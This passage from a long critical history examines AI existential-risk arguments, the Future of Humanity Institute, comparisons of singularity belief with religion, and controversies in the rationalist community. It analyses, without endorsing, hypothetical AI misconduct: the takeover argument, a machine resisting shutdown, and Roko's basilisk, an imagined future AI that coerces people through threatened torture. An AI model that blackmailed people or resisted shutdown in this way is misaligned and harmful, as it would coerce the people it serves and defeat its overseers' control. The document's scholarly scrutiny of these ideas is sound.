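Bostrom puts the expected gain at 100 million lives or more, which hardly any charity could match. If only the eight billion people alive today counted, the same reduction in risk would be worth 80 lives, so nearly all of the value comes from people who do not yet exist.

His second calculation allows for space travel and computer minds. It starts from $10^{52}$ lives, assumes a 1% chance that this figure is right, and lowers the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-20}$. The product is $10^{30}$ lives, but Bostrom writes "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is $10^{20}$. A reader who tried to repeat the calculation asked about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. Bostrom's number is too low by a factor of ten billion, yet correcting it changes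 none of his recommendations, which shows that the other quantities in the calculation no longer affect them.

Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a reward. However little the man trusts him, the stranger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. By the same reasoning, a huge imagined future can justify almost any expense on almost any guess. Bostrom published a paper called "Pascal's mugging" in 2009, which the Future of Humanity Institute lists among its key works. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a final report by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, concedes that the puzzle has "obvious implications" for research on exotic risks.

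Bostrom's side has two main answers. The first is that the risk is not tiny, so at 25%, or even 1%, the argument is not a Pascal's mugging. This is a good reply to people who think extinction is too improbable to discuss, but the expected value of an action depends on how much it changes the risk. A donor who knows that the risk is 10% still doesn't know whether her gift will lower it by a millionth, leave it unchanged or raise it. Karnofsky suspected in 2012 that the Singularity Institute's work would, if anything, raise it, and multiplying by $10^{16}$ makes a small harm as enormous as a small benefit.

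The other answer, from Sandberg, is that when one factor exceeds another by many orders of magnitude, the conclusion holds despite a good deal of uncertainty, as long as the uncertainty is smaller than the gap. Physics puts some limits on how many people the future could contain, but nothing comparable limits a guess about how far one research paper reduces the risk of extinction. Writing about reassurances over particle accelerators, three FHI researchers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg, pointed out that when a calculated probability is very small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can be larger than the result. Their point applies equally to a claimed reduction of $10^{-8}$.

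The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection to the sum in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He begins by distinguishing cumulative risk, the chance of disaster over the whole future, from the risk in this century, which is mostly what people alive now can affect. In a simple model where every century carries the same risk $r$, humanity can expect to get through $(1-r)/r$ centuries, which is 4 when $r$ is 20%. Removing all of this century's risk would raise the figure to $1/r$, which is 5. The gain is one century, whatever $r$ is. With $r$ at 20% and Bostrom's assumption of a billion people at a time, his reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would be worth about 50 lives instead of a hundred million.

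Recovering the larger figure requires assuming that the danger is temporary and will fall almost to nothing after the present period. Bostrom suggested in 2002 that humankind was approaching "a critical phase in its career", and he expected superintelligence to reduce the risks that came after it. This argument resembles millenarian belief more closely than most of his writing does, because it needs a short time of peril followed by a very long age of safety. History might take that shape, but the arithmetic assumes it and so cannot be evidence for it. The arithmetic is also unnecessary if the risk is large and people can noticeably reduce it. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save, on average, 80 million of the people now living, so the dispute returns to whether the risk is real.

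### From the Extropians to Oxford

The 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, whose publisher, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, is a transhumanist think tank. Oxford's record of the paper lists it as peer reviewed and gives Bostrom's affiliation at the time as Yale. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom and Sandberg, one of his earliest recruits there, had both joined the Extropians in the 1990s.

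FHI opened in 2005 as a three-year project, funded by a small part of the technology author James Martin's gift to Oxford. In *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the institute, the journalist Tom Ough repeats a story that Martin was "blown away" when he heard Bostrom, its founder, talk about existential risk and transhumanism. Martin believed that this would be a "make or break century", so he and Bostrom agreed from the start.

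The institute spent its first years largely on the ethics of human enhancement, with money from the European Union. It had three paid researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg remembers that they felt obliged to write papers other academics would recognise as academic, and that professors from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels. In November 2006 it started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which LessWrong grew out of.

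In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and FHI held a conference on the same theme. Yudkowsky spoke at the conference. The book includes his chapter and one by the sociologist James Hughes that compares expectations of this kind with millennial belief.

### *Superintelligence* and its readers

Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence*. FHI shared an early manuscript at its first conference on AI, in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis gave a talk soon after founding DeepMind. Oxford University Press published the book in 2014. It became a *New York Times* bestseller, and Bostrom spoke at the United Nations the following year. Elon Musk, the book's most famous promoter, promoted Bostrom's ideas on Twitter for most of a decade and gave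 £1m for research at FHI, according to GHLL's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher* (2024).

The AI researcher Stuart Russell's support mattered more, since it helped change Karnofsky's mind. But Russell had given the keynote address at a conference that FHI hosted in Oxford in September 2013, a year before the book came out. Some of the book's warm reception therefore came from people who already knew its author. That makes their support a little less independent than Karnofsky's account suggests, though Russell was a leading professor of computer science with a reputation to lose and no obvious need of a small philosophy institute.

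Other readers were unimpressed, including the philosopher John Searle. Reviewing the book in the *New York Review of Books* in October 2014, he argued that computers have no real beliefs or desires, and so no malice to fear. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require machines to be malicious or conscious. A chess program can capture a queen without having desires in Searle's sense. Many people working in AI complained that there was no science in AI safety, which was a more awkward objection for FHI. Its researchers responded by publishing at AI conferences on topics such as how to build a learning system that people can safely interrupt. They also surveyed AI experts about the future. According to Sandberg, the experts agreed on little, and there is good reason to doubt that their answers are accurate forecasts.

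The most substantial criticism came from within Bostrom's own institute. Eric Drexler, the pioneer of nanotechnology, had joined FHI in 2011. FHI published his *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that most uses of very capable AI don't require an agent with goals of its own, and that many separate services could supply the same benefits with less danger. The argument is similar to Karnofsky's case for tools, but worked out at length. Like Karnofsky, Drexler underestimated how much developers would want agents.

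### Work outside the argument about AI

By the late 2010s FHI had about 40 staff, many of them working on subjects that even a hostile reader would call ordinary research. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and the zoologist Michael Bonsall used the fossil record to estimate the highest plausible rate of human extinction from natural hazards, and concluded that the larger dangers must be man-made. Early in 2020 FHI's biosecurity team warned colleagues to prepare to work from home. During the pandemic FHI researchers built a forecasting service that reached 10,000 users a day, and Jan Brauner and colleagues published a comparison in *Science* of how well different government measures had slowed the virus.

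In 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI to start a programme on AI governance, the study of how states and companies should manage the technology. The programme became FHI's largest team, and its members wrote about Chinese AI policy and the malicious use of AI, subjects that matter whether or not a machine ever takes over. Calling FHI a doomsday institute leaves out a large part of what it did. But good work on epidemics supports a forecast about superintelligence only by suggesting that the people involved could do careful research.

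### What the university added

Critics say the claim's proponents borrowed Oxford's authority, and the best evidence comes from FHI itself. In Sandberg's report, one member lists "legitimization" among the things the institute gave those who came after. In a 2018 poem, Bostrom is glad that at Oxford "our unusual proclivities / are shielded from ridicule". Sandberg says the institute gave little weight to credentials or mainstream acceptance and tried to protect its people from ordinary academic pressures. Oxford University Press brought Yudkowsky, who held no academic post, readers he would never have reached through a mailing list.

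Bostrom's post at Oxford is good evidence that he was a competent philosopher, but it gives an outsider who treats his warning as testimony little reason to believe it. The university had not examined the argument and found it sound. FHI existed because a donor admired its founder, and universities employ many people whose colleagues reject their views.

Defenders argue that bringing a claim into a university makes it easier to criticize. Bostrom had to define his terms for other philosophers, and a named, precisely stated thesis gives critics something to refute. Thorstad could recompute the value of survival because Bostrom had published his numbers. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves accepts that a small reduction in the risk of such a catastrophe could plausibly have very great expected value, but still thinks the concept needs examination. Little of this scrutiny happened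 while the discussion stayed on the Extropians' list. Academic scrutiny tested definitions and inferences, but no referee could test whether a superintelligence would turn on its makers.

### The email and the closure

In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology on his website for an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in the mid-1990s. In the email he wrote that black people are more stupid than white people, said that he liked the sentence and thought it true, and used a racial slur while describing how others would hear it. He said he had heard that somebody was searching the list's archives for embarrassing material. He repudiated the email and called the slur repulsive. He said only that whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups was not his field, and that he would leave the question to people who knew more. Many readers thought the apology poor because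 it withdrew the language more clearly than the claim. Oxford investigated and, according to Bostrom, found that the apology was sincere and that he did not hold racist views.

The email is evidence about Bostrom and about what a member of that list could write in the 1990s, but not about whether a machine would resist being switched off. Some critics argue that it belongs to a wider pattern. When the institute closed the next year, Cherwell put their charge in its headline, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*.

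Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024. According to the institute, its parent, the Faculty of Philosophy, had frozen its fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided late in 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Getting one small grant into FHI's account, after everybody had approved it, took reading and writing 308 emails, an amount of work that one administrator named "the Oxford". The AI governance team had left in 2021 to escape the same rules. Sandberg also blames FHI for neglecting university politics, misjudging several times how its messages would sound to other parts of Oxford, and keeping an informal structure for too long as it grew.

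The university said much less. It gave a statement to the philosophy blog Daily Nous, which posted it in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*. The statement also appears in a LessWrong discussion, *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. Oxford called the decision difficult, thanked the researchers for an important contribution, and expected others at the university to carry on with the subject. It gave no reason, and nothing in the statement suggests that it had judged the argument about AI to be wrong. The email cannot have started the quarrel, because the freeze came more than two years before the apology, but it may have made the institute harder to defend when the contracts came up.

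## 2007 to 2012: Scholars describe belief in the singularity as a faith

In FHI's early years at Oxford, scholars of religion began to study the people who expected a singularity. Some people already called the singularity the "techno-rapture", after the rescue of the righteous that many American evangelicals expect in the last days. The scholars wanted to know how similar the two beliefs were, and a few philosophers later asked whether singularitarians had any grounds for their belief except faith.

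### Geraci and the promise of new bodies

Robert Geraci, whose work Crockford drew on, did the close reading needed to compare belief in the singularity with apocalyptic religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect purified bodies to live in when it comes. In the ancient books he cites, such as 4 Ezra and Revelation, God has already fixed the outcome and will soon defeat the evil that makes good people suffer. Human beings are too tainted by sin to enter the new kingdom as they are, so they will receive glorified, angelic bodies.

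Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, finds all of this except God in four books, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and two by Kurzweil. Their alienation is from the body, because brains learn slowly and forget quickly. Moravec calls the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of a person's death. Their new world is virtual, and in it machine minds spread through the universe and turn dumb matter into thought. People will enter it by uploading their minds into computers, after which they will need only robot or simulated bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect future computers to bring back the dead by simulating them closely enough. They treat all of this as inevitable.

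Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that both stories have two stages. In the Christian story, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God makes everything new. In the books about AI, technology creates an earthly paradise before minds abandon biology. The theologian Cole-Turner (2012) similarly compared Kurzweil to Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller treated current events as signs of Christ's return.

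The comparison is strong because a forecast about computers needs none of these things. Somebody could extrapolate the growth of computing power and expect very capable machines without also expecting to live forever or meet the dead. The source of these hopes is harder to establish. Geraci attributes them to the Jewish and Christian beliefs that pervade Western culture, and he contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots. The roboticist Minoru Asada says that Japanese people see a machine as a friend or partner. But one country is weak evidence, and Geraci has since acknowledged that Japanese officials and companies worked hard to make robots welcome. People without a Christian upbringing also want to avoid death, so Kurzweil may promise immortality for the same reason Saint Paul did, without having borrowed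 the idea from him.

The writers Geraci studies promise salvation. Neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom wrote any of his main texts, and the takeover argument has no step in which anybody gets a new body. Both men's hopes do resemble that promise, since Yudkowsky's Utopia offered endless life and Bostrom counted a failure to become posthuman as an existential disaster. The hopeful books also describe destruction. Moravec writes that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that this may be the routine fate of humans who remain on Earth. He doesn't seem alarmed, but a reader who accepted his forecast and found it alarming would arrive at something like Yudkowsky's warning.

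In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot (2026) applies Geraci's pattern directly to the fear of extinction. Thelot describes six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In this scheme, superintelligence is the Antichrist and the researcher who makes it safe is the saviour. Thelot infers from these similarities that policymakers should give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears behind them.

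But Thelot's pattern combines the claims of two different groups. Optimists such as Kurzweil prophesy escape from the body, and the people who warn of a threat to survival think those optimists are about to get everyone killed. The inference to policy fails because a real danger can also fit the pattern. Thelot's secular example of the rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid, and no government should ignore a real asteroid because it fits the pattern. Geraci never drew Thelot's conclusion. He thought that religious promises in popular science matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence public debate and funding.

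### Hughes and the biases of believers

James Hughes wrote about fear as well as hope. He tried to separate grounded assessments of risk from what he called their "psycho-cultural baggage", both in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), and in *Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases*, a lecture at FHI's conference (Hughes, 2008).

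Hughes starts from Christian disagreements about the millennium. Premillennialists think the world must get much worse before Christ returns and nobody can change the timing, so a believer can only save souls while there is time. Postmillennialists think people must build the kingdom before Christ returns. Amillennialists think the millennium has already begun. The founder of the Oneida Community, a nineteenth-century commune in New York, taught that the Second Coming had occurred in AD 70 and that believers should therefore give up monogamy and private property. Hughes finds the same attitudes among people with no religion. A Marxist who waits for capitalism to destroy itself is a kind of premillennialist, and a Leninist who thinks a revolutionary vanguard must lead the workers to the promised land is a postmillennialist.

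Hughes draws four biases from this history. Utopian optimists overrate the chance of a wonderful outcome, and apocalyptic pessimists overrate the chance of a terrible one. Fatalists think that nothing people do will make a difference. Messianists think that one person, group or project has a unique role in bringing about the new age.

Hughes's example of a utopian is Kurzweil, who also has the fatalist's confidence that events will run their course, since he insists that technical progress continued through wars, plagues and depressions. Hughes cites historians who answer that Kurzweil leaves out the technologies that stalled. He also cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who noticed that most people who predict electronic immortality expect it to arrive just within their own lifetimes. His example of a pessimist is Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who in 2000 called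 on the world to give up genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology voluntarily. In 2012 Hughes added the Singularity Institute as his example of messianism. He described its work as a half-monastic effort to build a god out of a machine and considered it a form of magical thinking. He recalled making this criticism in 2008, but his chapter from that year mentions neither the institute nor Yudkowsky.

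The label fits the institute of that period fairly well, because the institute hoped to build the decisive machine itself. But the label concerns the remedy, and a danger may be real even if the people who first notice it overestimate their own role. Hughes's history also weakens the comparison between extinction and the Book of Revelation. He found very few movements that expected an end with no redemption after it. Even Ragnarok, the Norse destruction of gods and men, leaves survivors and a new Earth. Belief in an unredeemed end became popular only after nuclear weapons arrived. The warning that AI may simply kill everyone therefore most closely resembles the fear of nuclear war, which Hughes calls well grounded.

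Hughes says he is not judging the evidence for any particular catastrophe. He considers great anxiety entirely warranted during the Cuban missile crisis, and says fatalism would be correct about a gamma-ray burst from colliding stars. He wants people who find one of these biases in themselves to reconsider the alternatives they have dismissed. He also thinks that apocalyptic fear can be useful. Crockford lists the year 2000 computer bug among the false alarms, but Hughes points to the hundreds of thousands of engineers who rewrote old software because people were frightened, and to the many analysts who believe this work prevented real failures. As a counterexample, he notes that in 2005 Joy and Kurzweil jointly condemned scientists for publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they saw as a recipe for a weapon. A year later, government researchers had used the genome to make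 an experimental vaccine.

*Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports a study in which people's beliefs about the end of the world predicted whether they wanted to prevent or ignore threats, including AI. This supports Hughes's general idea that such beliefs change how people respond to danger, though a correlation in the general public is weak evidence about specialists.

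Hughes's practical test was political, because he thought that people with any of the four biases underrate what voters and governments can do. FHI did not do well on this test at first, since it started its AI governance programme nine years after the book came out. But its director, Bostrom, had included the criticism in the book, immediately before a chapter by Yudkowsky on the psychological biases that distort judgements of global risk. Hughes was himself a transhumanist, on the left, and had founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom. By 2012 he was complaining that libertarians and singularitarians had pushed the left off the board of the World Transhumanist Association, and that Thiel's money had helped them to dominate the movement. He wrote his harsher words about the Singularity Institute after this quarrel, which is a reason to discount them more than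 his earlier analysis.

Hughes wrote that most singularitarians angrily rejected any comparison with religion. He found a defence on Wikipedia that he guessed one of them had written. It lists several differences from religion: the outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, insiders have no privileges, and nobody takes revenge on unbelievers. This describes Yudkowsky's position well but Kurzweil's poorly, because Kurzweil is much surer of the outcome. Others minded the comparison less. Kurzweil's book includes a joke photograph of him as a street prophet, holding a sign that announces the singularity is near. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (Cannon, 2011), Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, agreed with a writer for *H+ Magazine* that the singularity is not in itself a religion but is compatible with religious views.

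### Chalmers's argument and the charge of fideism

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the singularitarians a better answer by setting out the argument so that critics could attack it one premise at a time. In "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010), he uses AI for a machine as intelligent as a human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for a superintelligence. He then reasons as follows.

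1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

Every step of Chalmers's argument assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention gets in the way, and he allows centuries for it. He supports the first premise by pointing out that the brain is a machine, which people might eventually copy, and that blind evolution produced it. The second premise requires that engineers reach AI by a method they can extend, as they can extend a computer program but not ordinary human reproduction. The third requires that a gain in intelligence bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines, a point on which Chollet and Good disagree. The conclusion leaves open what a superintelligence would want. Chalmers therefore supports only the first two steps of the takeover argument, which both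 those who welcome superintelligence and those who fear it accept. Predicting extinction also requires the remaining steps.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord and his co-author Alexander Bringsjord thought that arguments of this sort failed completely. They outlined their case in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011) and published it in full the next year with Paul Bello. A fideist thinks it right to believe something without evidence, or even against it.

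1. The claim that the singularity will happen within about a century is weighty, and it concerns something that nobody has seen.
2. A belief of that kind can rest only on deductive argument, on direct perception or on faith.
3. The deductive arguments for the singularity fail.
4. What people can perceive counts against it.
5. So people who believe in the singularity believe it on faith.

They add that faith has no standing in science and engineering. Some Christians, such as Kierkegaard, have defended fideism, but Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz thought it little better than wishful thinking. The Bringsjords therefore rank belief in the singularity below most religion, calling it "a religious view of the lowest order".

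Their second premise leaves out most of what people know about the future. A seismologist who expects a great earthquake in California this century has neither seen it nor proved that it will come, but she does not rely on faith, because she infers it from past earthquakes and the strain in the rock. The Bringsjords also describe a more moderate rationalism, which asks for an "evident" argument instead of a proof and might accept the seismologist's inference. But by that standard they can no longer defeat the singularitarian by showing that his premises are uncertain, which is how they deal with Chalmers's first premise in the full version. They suppose that human minds might work like infinite-time Turing machines, imaginary computers that can complete infinitely many steps. No ordinary computer could match such a mind, so AI would not be certain to arrive.

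Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute replied that cognitive science gives no reason to think that brains exceed ordinary computers. He was right about the evidence, but the Bringsjords and Bello needed only to remove certainty, and the mere possibility that brains exceed ordinary computers is enough for that. However, a belief can be reasonable without being certain. If somebody gives each of Chalmers's three premises a probability of 80%, assuming the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of $0.8^3$, or about 51%. Someone who believes the conclusion with 51% confidence may have misjudged the premises, but she has not made a leap of faith.

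Their fourth premise is out of date. They wrote that a sharp toddler easily outdoes any machine at conversation, which was fair in 2011, but language models now converse far better than toddlers. Anyone who took machines' poor conversation as evidence against the singularity should take this improvement as at least slight evidence for it.

They also complained that they had found no account in singularitarians' writings of how superhuman intelligence would differ from the human kind. Vinge, who replied to them in the same volume, described a machine that could pass for human in a long and searching conversation but ran much faster. He called this weak superhumanity, because he expected superhuman intelligence to go well beyond it. He also wrote that pure rationalism is of little use outside mathematics, and that people who have to plan for an uncertain future consider several scenarios and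 watch for signs of each. Vinge admitted that some of those involved might be believing on faith. He didn't mind, because entrepreneurs who believe too much sometimes produce wonderful inventions, but that is a weak defence when the invention might kill people.

The charge of fideism concerns a person's grounds for belief, so it can apply to fearful predictions as well as hopeful ones. But it works only against someone who believes that the singularity will happen. A person may take precautions because she thinks it might, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance without believing that her house will burn down. Bringsjord and his co-authors expressly set aside cases like Pascal's wager, where the size of the stakes gives a person a reason to believe, but Bostrom's case for caution depends heavily on the stakes. Their charge applies better to MIRI's later claim that extinction is the expected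 outcome, because a claim that strong needs evidence of a high probability. Even then they would be criticising the believer, since they concluded that singularitarians are fideists whatever the future holds and did not deny that a singularity might come.

### Proudfoot on living as software

In 2012 the philosopher Diane Proudfoot asked whether the hope of living forever as software was science or faith. She discussed Kurzweil, Moravec and the physicist Frank Tipler. Unlike Geraci, she also included Bostrom, the director of an institute that warned of extinction, in her comparison with religion. She compared their promises with scripture. Isaiah writes that the dead will live again, and Paul that the physical body will rise as a spiritual one, while Tipler and Moravec expect future computers to restore the dead as simulations.

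Geraci had left open whether anybody could keep such promises, and Proudfoot raised a logical difficulty with them. People who hope to upload themselves usually hold that a person is a pattern, and that anything with the right pattern is that person. If a technician makes two uploads, $B$ and $C$, of a woman $A$, this view implies that $A = B$ and $A = C$, and therefore that $B = C$. But $B$ and $C$ may wake up in different cities and lead separate lives, so they are two people, and at least one of them is not $A$. A defender might say that an upload is the original person as long as nobody makes a second one. Proudfoot answers that a mere copy remains a mere copy even when it is the only one. Parfit had suggested that we stop caring about identity, because to die and leave such a copy is "about as good as ordinary survival", but anyone who accepts this gives up on literally living for ever.

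Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist who commented on her essay, agreed about the religious parallel and thought it obvious that religion had directly inspired the technical version. He called her treatment of identity "analytic nitpicking", arguing that scientists and engineers do not care about distinctions that make no practical difference. This distinction would surely matter to a person deciding whether to let a machine take her brain apart, but it does not affect the takeover argument, which does not require anyone to survive as software.

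Proudfoot also tried to explain the appeal of these hopes with terror management theory, a proposal by a group of psychologists that people cope with the knowledge of death by holding on to beliefs that seem to offer a way past it. She concedes in a footnote that this does not falsify the singularity hypothesis, any more than it falsifies the claims of religion. The theory does not easily explain the fear of AI, because someone seeking comfort would more naturally believe that AI is harmless. Geraci and Robinson report a suggestion by the anthropologist Beth Singler that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear. That would help explain why the same people so often feel both, but people are also anxious about real dangers, so it would not show that the fear is unfounded.

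Proudfoot agrees on one point with those who warn about superintelligence. Tipler believes that the supreme intelligence at the end of history will love us and therefore make us immortal. Proudfoot calls this unjustified anthropomorphism, since we have no grounds for assuming that such a different being would have human feelings. Yudkowsky had begun to doubt the same assumption by 2001. Proudfoot's argument, if correct, removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to rescue people, but it gives no reason to think that a superintelligence would leave them alone.

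## 2010 to 2025: Accounts of the rationalist community as a sect

Geraci and Hughes compared singularitarian writing with religious belief. Other critics looked at how the believers behaved, and some called the rationalist community, the movement around Yudkowsky and LessWrong, a cult. A group can mistreat its members whether or not its beliefs are true, so the accusation needs evidence about conduct. Early press coverage offered little of it. HuffPost's *A Singular Sort of Cult* attributed Kurzweil's date of 2045 to Yudkowsky's movement and found the beliefs cult-like, but reported nothing about how the Singularity Institute treated anybody and called the institute's finances "for the most part admirably transparent".

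### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument about a future AI that would torture people who had failed to help create it. *Roko's basilisk*, LessWrong's own account of the affair, explains the reasoning through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get $10 each, and if both defect they get $1 each. If only one defects, he gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the standard theory of rational choice recommends it. But a player who faces an exact copy of herself knows that the copy will choose as she does, so she is choosing between $10 and $1 and does better to cooperate. Yudkowsky had proposed a "timeless" decision theory that gives this answer, because it accounts for such links between choices even when neither choice causes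 the other.

Roko applied the theory to the Friendly AI that Yudkowsky hoped for, one that would pursue humanity's own goals while allowing for moral progress.

1. Such an AI would want people to have created it as early as possible.
2. Someone who could predict that it would punish her for not helping would have a reason to help.
3. The AI's later choice and her earlier prediction are linked, so by timeless decision theory the AI might have a reason to carry out the punishment.
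4. It would aim the threat especially at people who had thought about this argument, since they were the likeliest to predict its behaviour.

A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, and merely reading Roko's argument supposedly put the reader in danger. Roko concluded that nobody should build this kind of AI.

Other users generally rejected the argument. By the time the AI exists, people have either helped or not, and torturing them uses up resources. Let $c$ be the value of those resources, $b$ the value of the earlier help, and $p$ how much that help depended on what the AI would really do rather than on what people guessed. The AI gains from punishing people only if $pb > c$. Nobody can inspect the code of a machine that does not exist, so $p$ is close to zero, and the AI would do better to let people believe the threat without carrying it out. People can also make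 it a rule to ignore blackmail, which removes the motive for it.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, told readers in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. He later said that he had never believed Roko's version but had thought some variant might be dangerous, and that he was shocked that someone who believed he had found such an idea would publish it. His comment at the time partly supports this account, since he doubted that anyone knew enough to be at risk. But he also took the danger seriously, writing that Roko had potentially given superintelligences a stronger motive "to do extremely evil things".

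The ban kept LessWrong's users from explaining what they thought, so outsiders supplied their own accounts. An anonymous editor of the website RationalWiki inferred from the deletion that the forum's members "really do believe" in the danger. Later editors read the argument as an appeal on behalf of Yudkowsky's project, though Roko had been attacking it. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* said that at least some members accepted all the premises. Roko had written that one person at the Singularity Institute was having nightmares about the idea. A popular retelling by IFLScience runs that sentence together with Yudkowsky's reply, so that Yudkowsky seems to be reporting the nightmares himself. LessWrong has an interest in playing the affair down, but it fairly complains that writers who describe a terrified forum cite little except the ban. Whatever the members believe, the ban is evidence about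 Yudkowsky, because a leader who deletes an argument and forbids discussion of it for years is behaving somewhat as the leader of a sect would.

### Singler's fieldwork

Singler, the anthropologist who saw anxiety behind both the hope and the fear, used the basilisk as a main example in a 2019 study. She had two field sites. The first was a two-day transhumanist conference that a student philosophical society held at an old British university. About sixty people attended, with four men to every woman. Singler sat through the panels and joined the discussion group for newcomers. The second site was LessWrong, where she mostly read without posting.

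Singler called the mood of the conference "existential hope". One speaker urged the audience to work on "phasing out suffering", and others looked forward to posthuman life beyond the Earth. The society was searching for one ultimate moral truth, which sounded to her like talk about God. When she said so in the newcomers' group, its members strongly denied it. On LessWrong she found "existential despair". Twitter users who watched a video of a leaping robot expressed fear in jokes and references to the *Terminator* films, while LessWrong users expressed it in long philosophical arguments. She suggests that AI makes people anxious because they perceive a mind where they don't expect one, and that the basilisk is an extreme case because people felt threatened by a mind that did not yet exist.

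Some of the forum's users had noticed the religious likeness themselves, comparing the basilisk to Pascal's wager or saying they had met the same idea in Sunday school. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without any, so many of them would have known such ideas from home.

Forum posts show only what people chose to write, not how many readers were frightened, how long the fear lasted, or whether they behaved differently afterwards. The basilisk is also unrepresentative of LessWrong, because it became famous for being strange. Singler follows the popular version in describing it as a reason to work towards the AI. But when a commenter told Roko in 2010 that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

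### Criticism from inside

Members of the community have raised the comparison too. In 2012 a LessWrong contributor complained, in *against "AI risk"*, that the institute and the forum concentrated on one sudden AI disaster and neglected engineered diseases, destructive wars and the spread of bad philosophies. The contributor said this sometimes gave "the impression of being a doomsday cult", and wondered whether any real doomsday cult admits that it doesn't know how the end will come. Carl Shulman replied that he had studied nuclear winter, asteroids, supervolcanoes and several other dangers, and had found none as large and as neglected as AI. He added that he was less worried about nanotechnology than Yudkowsky was.

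Jessica Taylor (2021) gave a far more serious account in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She described her years as a researcher at MIRI, from 2015 to 2017, and her contact with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on clear thinking. A former member of Leverage Research, another organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, had just described the harm she suffered there, and Taylor thought most of the same harm had also occurred around MIRI and CFAR.

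Taylor wrote that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner. Researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on. People discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when AI would arrive, because they thought discussing it might bring dangerous AI closer. Several told her that without Yudkowsky there would have been no real chance of saving the world. In conversations called "debugging", one person, usually the one with more power, looked for faults in the other's thinking. In October 2017 Taylor had a psychotic break, which involved psychedelic drugs, and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had come to believe that she could destroy everything with subtle movements of her mind. She asked whether this was surprising after people had encouraged her for more than a year to think that a blog post could destroy the world.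 She knew of at least three other psychiatric hospitalisations in the immediate social circle.

Taylor did not think "cult" was the most useful word. She wrote that ordinary companies also damage their employees, and that she did not regret choosing MIRI over a job at Google.

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied that Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood some conversations. She had described a plan in which a small group would take over the world with the help of a narrow AI. Soares said this was his best concrete idea, not something he was confident would work, and that by "we" he had meant humanity, not MIRI. Taylor added a link to his correction. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's best-known bloggers, blamed the breakdowns on a circle around Michael Vassar, a former head of MIRI who had become a critic of it. Alexander wrote that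 this circle combined psychedelic drugs with the idea that ordinary society is hopelessly corrupt, though he admitted that he lacked hard evidence for all his points. Vassar disputed this. After they talked, Alexander added that they agreed there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in one part of the community, but disagreed about Vassar's role in it.

Taylor reported in her follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*, that her earlier post had more than 200 points before Alexander commented, then fell to 61 while his comment rose to 382. LessWrong's readers had upvoted a severe criticism of their own institutions, then apparently downvoted it on the word of a popular writer who could not prove his claims.

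Her account also affects how much outsiders should trust the group's forecasts. Someone told her that if she doubted human-level AI was near, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality". She notes that Yudkowsky himself would reject this way of arguing. But where colleagues press doubters like this, ten researchers who expect human-level AI soon may not have formed their opinions independently.

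### The Zizians

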